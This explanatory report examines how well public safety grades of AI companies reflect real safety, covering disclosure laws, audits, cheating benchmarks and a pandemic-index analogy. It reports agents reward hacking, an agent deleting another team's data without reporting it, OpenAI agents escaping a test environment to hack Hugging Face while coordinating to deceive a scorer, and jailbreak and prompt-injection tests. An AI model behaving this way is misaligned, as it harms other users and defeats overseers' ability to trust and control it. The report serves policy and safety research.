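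This improved the picture of DeepSeek's practice, because the company had seemed not to test its model for safety but had in fact done a fair amount of testing. The picture of the model itself is more mixed, since anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter. The paper also leaves open whether DeepSeek ran the tests before the release and kept them private, or ran them later because reviewers asked. Graders had missed a real practice only if the tests came before the release; otherwise they had been right that there was nothing to find.

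DeepSeek got little visible credit for the tests. The Transparency Index gives a point for risk evaluations only if a company publishes them when it releases the model, and DeepSeek isn't among the four companies that earned it. The AI Safety Index's winter edition covered evidence up to November 2025, after the paper came out, but the Institute's summary of DeepSeek's progress mentions the company's work on standards and employees who had spoken about AI risks, not the safety tests. The Institute still advised DeepSeek to publish "basic model evaluations". The *Nature* paper therefore probably contributed little to DeepSeek's 0.65-point gain that winter.

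OpenAI looked worse after its exit agreements became public. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreements also forbade signers to mention that the restriction existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed about the provision. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

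The agreements also suppressed other evidence, because they gave former staff, the people best placed to complain, strong financial reasons to keep quiet. A grader who looked at OpenAI in 2023 and found few complaints from former staff might have mistaken this for a sign of a healthy culture. The leak came months before the first AI Safety Index, so there is no earlier grade to compare with later ones to see how much the leak would have changed the result.

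In December 2024, when that first Index appeared, Google DeepMind told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that its approach to AI safety "extends beyond what's captured". This is true of practically any company, and it would justify a higher grade only if the practices the Index missed were better than the ones it included.

Google DeepMind's later survey answers offer a little evidence on whether it had been underrated. It did have a whistleblowing policy, which reviewers welcomed, but it also had the arrangement with its testers that they criticized. Its score rose by 0.32 in that edition, while the score of OpenAI, whose survey participation did not change, rose by 0.21. If the extra 0.11 came from the survey, which is far from certain, Google DeepMind had been slightly underrated. Leaks, by contrast, are a biased sample of hidden practices, because employees and journalists rarely bother to expose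 a careful security program.

### What companies must now report

Since 2025, legislators have turned some voluntary disclosures into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the furthest along. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, the act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish reports about their safety testing and precautions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish detailed safety frameworks.

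These frameworks must cover how the company secures unreleased model weights, so graders now have legally required evidence on a practice they could hardly assess before. A company may remove details that would endanger its security or reveal trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. A redaction described this way is more useful than an ordinary blank because graders can tell that something exists and see the company's reason for withholding it.

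SB 53 also gives the state information that the public doesn't get. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the office confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The act exempts these reports and summaries, along with whistleblower reports, from the state's public records law. Officials can share some of this material with legislators and other agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

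From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymized and combined annual summaries of the incidents. These will help people judge how often things go wrong in the industry, but they will be of little use for grading individual developers. If the office reports 12 incidents among five developers, any one of the five could have had none or all 12.

The first prominent test of the incident rules came when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The public learned about the hack because OpenAI disclosed it. A competitor with a similar incident could apparently have said nothing and still complied with that part of the law.

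The whistleblower protections also have gaps. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The act mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a security problem might not qualify, although such an engineer would see many of the practices missing from safety grades.

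New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have joined California's SB 53 as enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy, but adds that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

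The European Union's rules also direct more information to officials than to the public. Companies can comply with the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models by following a Code of Practice, and have faced penalties for breaking those requirements since August 2, 2026. When Wan and colleagues were writing in late 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among those that had not signed. Under the code, signatories need only consider publishing the documents they prepare, but the act itself requires every developer, signatory or not, to publish a summary of its training data.

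The table shows who receives the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and test reports (California) | Everyone | The documents, with some details removed |
| Reports of critical incidents (California) | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized annual summaries from 2027 |
| Assessments of risks from internal use (California) | Office of Emergency Services, in summary | No right of access |
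| Summaries of training data (EU) | Everyone | The summaries |
| Safety documents under the Code of Practice (EU) | EU regulators | Whatever the company decides to publish |
| External tests before release | The testers and the company | Whatever the company lets the testers publish |

In only two of the six rows are graders legally entitled to documents about a named company. Those documents are valuable because every company the law covers must answer the same questions, which makes the answers easier to compare. But the companies still write the documents themselves, and an incident report that only the state can read does not make a scorecard more complete.

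### Audits with confidential access

An independent auditor could examine what a company is unwilling to publish. Several developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they were much more open with their customers than with the public. A large customer may therefore know things about a company's practices that a grader doesn't, although the customer may have agreed not to repeat them.

California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations to assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. State officials made further recommendations in November 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They want independent testing to be compulsory throughout a model's training,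 development and use, and they want companies to report more kinds of incident. These recommendations are not yet law.

How much audits improve public grades will depend on what auditors can publish, but they wouldn't need to reveal much. An auditor could test every company's protection of its weights against the same standard, for example whether a well-funded criminal group could steal them, and publish only whether each company passed. Graders could then include weight security as an indicator, and attackers would learn little beyond which companies had failed. Since even that would help attackers, an auditor might give a company a few months to fix its defenses before naming it.

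A company that can hire and dismiss its own auditor has some control over the verdict. The Institute's reviewers raised this objection about Google DeepMind's paid testers. If companies could also decide whether to release the results, graders would again have to guess what a blank meant.

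## Whether documented practice tracks actual safety

An audit can show that a company follows a practice, but not that companies with more such practices build safer systems. One way to investigate this is to compare the companies' grades with the results of tests that outsiders run on their models. A company can't improve or hide those results by changing how much it publishes about itself.

### Company grades and cheating rates

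The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker gives results for 17 safety benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, which means cheating to get credit for a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

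The table compares the cheating rates with the companies' scores in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. Z.ai's range is the one Faisal gives for four models with freely available weights. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, names Z.ai among the developers of such models with the worst results.

| Company | Index score | Share of runs in which its models cheated |
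|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 19.5% (another Gemini 4 model), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Between 16.6% and 44.1% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Ranking the five companies by their best models gives the same order as the Index, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. Only five of the 120 possible orders match the Index or differ from it by one swap of neighbors, so if grades and cheating were unrelated, agreement this close would occur about 4% of the time. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in early June, months before the newest of these models came out, so the grades also did reasonably well as a forecast.

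The agreement is weaker if each company is judged by its worst model, because Google DeepMind then drops from third to last. Its models' cheating rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A company grade can't explain such differences between models from the same company, because companies don't rewrite their whistleblowing policies for every model. A customer who wants an agent that doesn't cheat would learn more from the test than from the grade.

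OpenAI's lead over Anthropic may be smaller than it looks, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The results also do not show that better-documented practice causes less cheating. Companies with more money and experience may be better at both documentation and training, and five companies are too few to separate these explanations.

Gray Swan isn't fully independent of the companies it tests. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but Faisal notes that it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

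Tests of safeguards divide the companies differently. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack tried, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

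Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all have a C+ in the Index's Risk Assessment domain, while xAI has a D-. The grade covers how well a company tests its models, so FAR.AI's results don't contradict it. But the equal grades did not mean equally strong safeguards, since Google's were weaker than the other two companies' in these models.

In Gray Swan's tests, Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. But attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies' ranking therefore depends on which kind of behavior a tester looks at.

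### What behavioral tests leave out

Makers of behavioral tests also leave out what is hard to score. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because so much depends on context. Its wider list of risks includes model theft, but it has put that off to a future version too.

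Test conditions can also affect the comparison. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs models with freely available weights locally, without separate safety filters. This reasonably simulates a determined attacker, who could download the weights and leave the filter off. But a poor result may then partly reflect the decision to release the weights, not just how the developer trained the model.

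Testers can also miss bad behavior. The UK AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in the full record of other models' reasoning and actions. The institute checked this monitor against examples that people had identified, but warns that the monitor may still miss some cheating and treats its figures as lower-bound estimates. A model could therefore appear more honest than another because its cheating is harder to detect.

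Agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most agents copied even cheats that Vaid had labeled as rejected.

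Faisal reports that in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. Four months later, OpenAI's new models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem in between, but the test measured agents working alone, so the low rates don't establish how a thousand of them would behave together.

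The Future of Life Institute advises treating benchmark results as "a floor", and several of its reviewers noted that models with strong scores had been involved in serious harm after release. Tests of a model also leave out most of what a company does. For example, a model that never cheats could still be dangerous if the company secures the model's weights poorly, because a thief could retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

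### How a pandemic tested a preparedness index

Public health provides a fuller test of grades based on visible practice. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 began to spread, scored countries' preparedness for epidemics using public information from governments and international bodies. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* reports scores of 83.5 for the United States, which ranked first, 77.9 for the United Kingdom, which ranked second, and 54.0 for New Zealand. The United States and the United Kingdom then suffered some of the heaviest early losses among rich countries, while New Zealand suffered some of the lightest.

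*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compares two measures of countries' preparedness with deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020. If preparedness saved lives, the correlations with deaths should have been negative, but they were 0.31 for the Global Health Security Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, the World Health Organization's voluntary assessment of countries. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. Two assessments of preparedness can therefore agree closely without either predicting outcomes.

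*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reported a similarly negative result for OECD countries in 2020. A reader that summer could reasonably have concluded that the index was useless.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with deaths per person in the major EU countries and the UK. The scores stayed the same throughout, but their correlation with deaths changed. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths, as the index's makers would have hoped.

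Some of the early result also came from comparing unlike countries and relying on official death counts. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of it to misclassified COVID-19 deaths and to highly developed countries' older populations and earlier outbreaks. Older people were much more likely to die of the disease, so a well-prepared country with an old population could have a high death rate even if its health system did well.

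*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for two of these problems in turn. The table shows how a country's death rate 300 days after its first reported case changed with each 10% increase on the index. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths. All three estimates adjust for pre-pandemic national income.

| Deaths counted | Ratio | Interval |
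|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for incomplete reporting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for incomplete reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

On reported deaths alone, better-prepared countries seemed to do about 3% worse for each step up the index. After both corrections, they did about 10% better. The evidence is still fairly weak because the interval for the corrected estimate only just reaches 1.00, although the effect was clearer at 100 days (0.84, with an interval of 0.75 to 0.95). A correlation between countries also can't prove that preparedness saved lives.

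Correcting the death counts accounted for the largest part of the change. Better-prepared countries had recorded more of their deaths, which made them look worse. The outcome data were not missing at random, and data on safety practices can be missing in the same way. Checking a grade against recorded harm therefore requires knowing who recorded the harm and how carefully they did it.

Counts of AI incidents have the same detection bias, and it is harder to correct. Researchers can estimate a country's uncounted COVID-19 deaths from its total number of deaths, which most governments record regardless of cause. Nobody keeps an equivalent count of everything that goes wrong inside AI companies.

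### When grades draw effort away from hidden work

Another problem arises if companies change what they do to raise their grades. In a 1991 article, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure, and explained why rewarding the measured tasks can backfire. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

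A simplified version leaves out the risk and measurement error in the original. Let *t* be a company's effort on documented safety work and *u* its effort on undocumented work. Each unit of documented effort earns a reward *a* through better grades, and each unit of undocumented effort is worth *b* to the company for its own reasons, such as fear of theft. The company chooses *t* and *u* to maximize:

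*at* + *bu* − (½*t*² + ½*u*² + *ctu*)

The part in parentheses is the cost of the effort. The number *c*, which lies between −1 and 1, shows how the two kinds of work interact. It is positive if they compete for the same staff or money, zero if they are independent, and negative if doing one makes the other easier. At the best choice, an extra unit of each kind of effort costs exactly what it earns:

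*a* = *t* + *cu* and *b* = *u* + *ct*

Solving these two equations gives:

*t* = (*a* − *cb*) / (1 − *c*²) and *u* = (*b* − *ca*) / (1 − *c*²)

A higher *a* always increases documented effort, but its effect on undocumented effort depends on *c*. Suppose *a* and *b* both start at 1, and then a new scorecard raises *a* to 1.5.

| How the two kinds of work interact | Documented effort | Undocumented effort |
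|---|---|---|
| They compete (*c* = 0.5) | 0.67 to 1.33 | 0.67 to 0.33 |
| They are independent (*c* = 0) | 1.00 to 1.50 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| They help each other (*c* = −0.5) | 2.00 to 2.67 | 2.00 to 2.33 |

When documented and undocumented safety work compete, the scorecard doubles the documented work and halves the rest. They might compete if the same few engineers write test reports and harden the company's servers. But the two kinds of work may also support each other. A company that has to describe its incident response in public may discover that it has no plan, and an engineer who builds good monitoring for a published evaluation can use it elsewhere.

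A company may become safer overall even when its hidden effort falls. If overall safety is (1 − *h*)*t* + *hu*, where *h* is the hidden share, a higher reward for documented work reduces overall safety only when *h* is greater than 1 / (1 + *c*). This threshold is 67% when *c* is 0.5, and it is never below 50%. The Index's hidden share, estimated at 12% to 35%, is well below the threshold, so by this measure the scorecard does more good than harm.

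That conclusion depends on adding the two kinds of work together, as scorecards do. If thieves who stole a model could undo every other precaution, safety would depend on whichever effort was weaker. In the first row of the table, the weaker effort falls from 0.67 to 0.33, so the company would become less safe even though its grade improved. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task can't be measured, an employer may do better to reward the measured task weakly or not at all.

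A company can have a good record on one kind of safety that hides a bad record on another, as the oil company BP did. In March 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety at its US refineries, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Injury rates mostly count falls, cuts and similar accidents, which are far more common. BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

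A refinery's injury rate can fall because its ladders are safer, even as its pressure equipment deteriorates and an explosion becomes more likely. The panel found mainly that managers misread the injury rate, which doesn't prove that preventing falls took effort away from maintaining equipment. The managers misread it even though they worked for BP and could inspect the refineries at any time. Outsiders who grade an AI company are much less likely to notice when its visible record no longer matches its hidden one.

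### What companies did with the advice

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 report lists some ways companies could raise future scores with "relatively modest effort". For four of the seven companies, these include publishing a full whistleblowing policy. If reviewers weighted indicators evenly, going from an F to an A on that indicator would have raised the overall score by up to 0.13 points (4.0 divided by 30, since Governance & Accountability then had five indicators). The same effort spent on protecting model weights would not have raised the score.

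Some of the advice was harder to follow than its heading implied. The Institute also told OpenAI to rebuild the capacity its safety team had lost, Meta to invest significantly more in technical safety research, and DeepSeek to fix an extreme vulnerability to jailbreaks before its next release. But a company that wanted to raise its grade with the least effort could tell which recommendations to follow first.

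The Future of Life Institute's report a year later shows how far companies followed some of the advice.

| Advice in Summer 2025 | Companies | Position in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Only Anthropic had done so; Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Neither had |
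| Do more risk assessment and publish it | Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek | Risk Assessment grades rose from D to D+ at Meta and from F to D- at xAI; the other two still had an F |
| Publish a plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | All seven | Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three |

If companies were working hard to please the graders, publishing the policy should have been the most popular item on the list, because it was the easiest. One company in four published it. Anthropic did, but gained little that outsiders can see, as its Governance & Accountability grade fell from A- to B over the same year. The reviewers and some of the indicators had changed, so the policy may have kept the grade from falling further.

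Anthropic also seems to have lost little by not repeating expensive trials. In Summer 2025, the Institute praised it for running the only human-participant trials on biological risk. A year later, no company had run a human uplift trial on the model under assessment, yet Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade was still a C+. Anthropic may have judged that its earlier trials, or other tests, were enough. Still, if a company gets the same grade with or without such trials, the grade gives it little reason to pay for them.

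Grading is also an unlikely reason for the companies' retreat from their pledges to pause development. The pledges were public and reviewers cared about them, so a company set on raising its grade would have kept them. Pressure from rivals is a better explanation, since the weakened pledges depend partly on what competitors do. The Index probably has too little influence so far to distort companies' work much, but that could change if regulators or large customers began to rely on it.

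People who favor publication can reply that even a document that takes little effort to produce gives outsiders something to check. By reading the published whistleblowing policies, reviewers for the 2026 Index found that even the best ones scored at or near zero on standards for investigating complaints and on quality assurance. Employees and journalists can press a company to fix specific faults like these. Scrutiny can change practice, as it did when OpenAI stopped enforcing the exit-agreement terms that restricted criticism of the company, but that change followed a leak to the press rather than a low grade.

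There is also evidence that a company can have a respectable policy and poor practice. Reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and had suppressed dissent in other ways. The Institute noticed the mismatch because it has a separate indicator for companies' track records.

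Grading has clearly led companies to disclose more, as when developers gave the Foundation Model Transparency Index information they had never published. The effect of grading on their safety work is much harder to isolate. Five companies in the 2026 Index had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching and probably mattered more than the grades.

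There is hardly any evidence on whether grading has drawn effort away from hidden work. Testing this would require data on how companies divided their safety staff and budgets before and after they were first graded. The Institute's 2024 question about security specialists could have been a start if later surveys had kept it.
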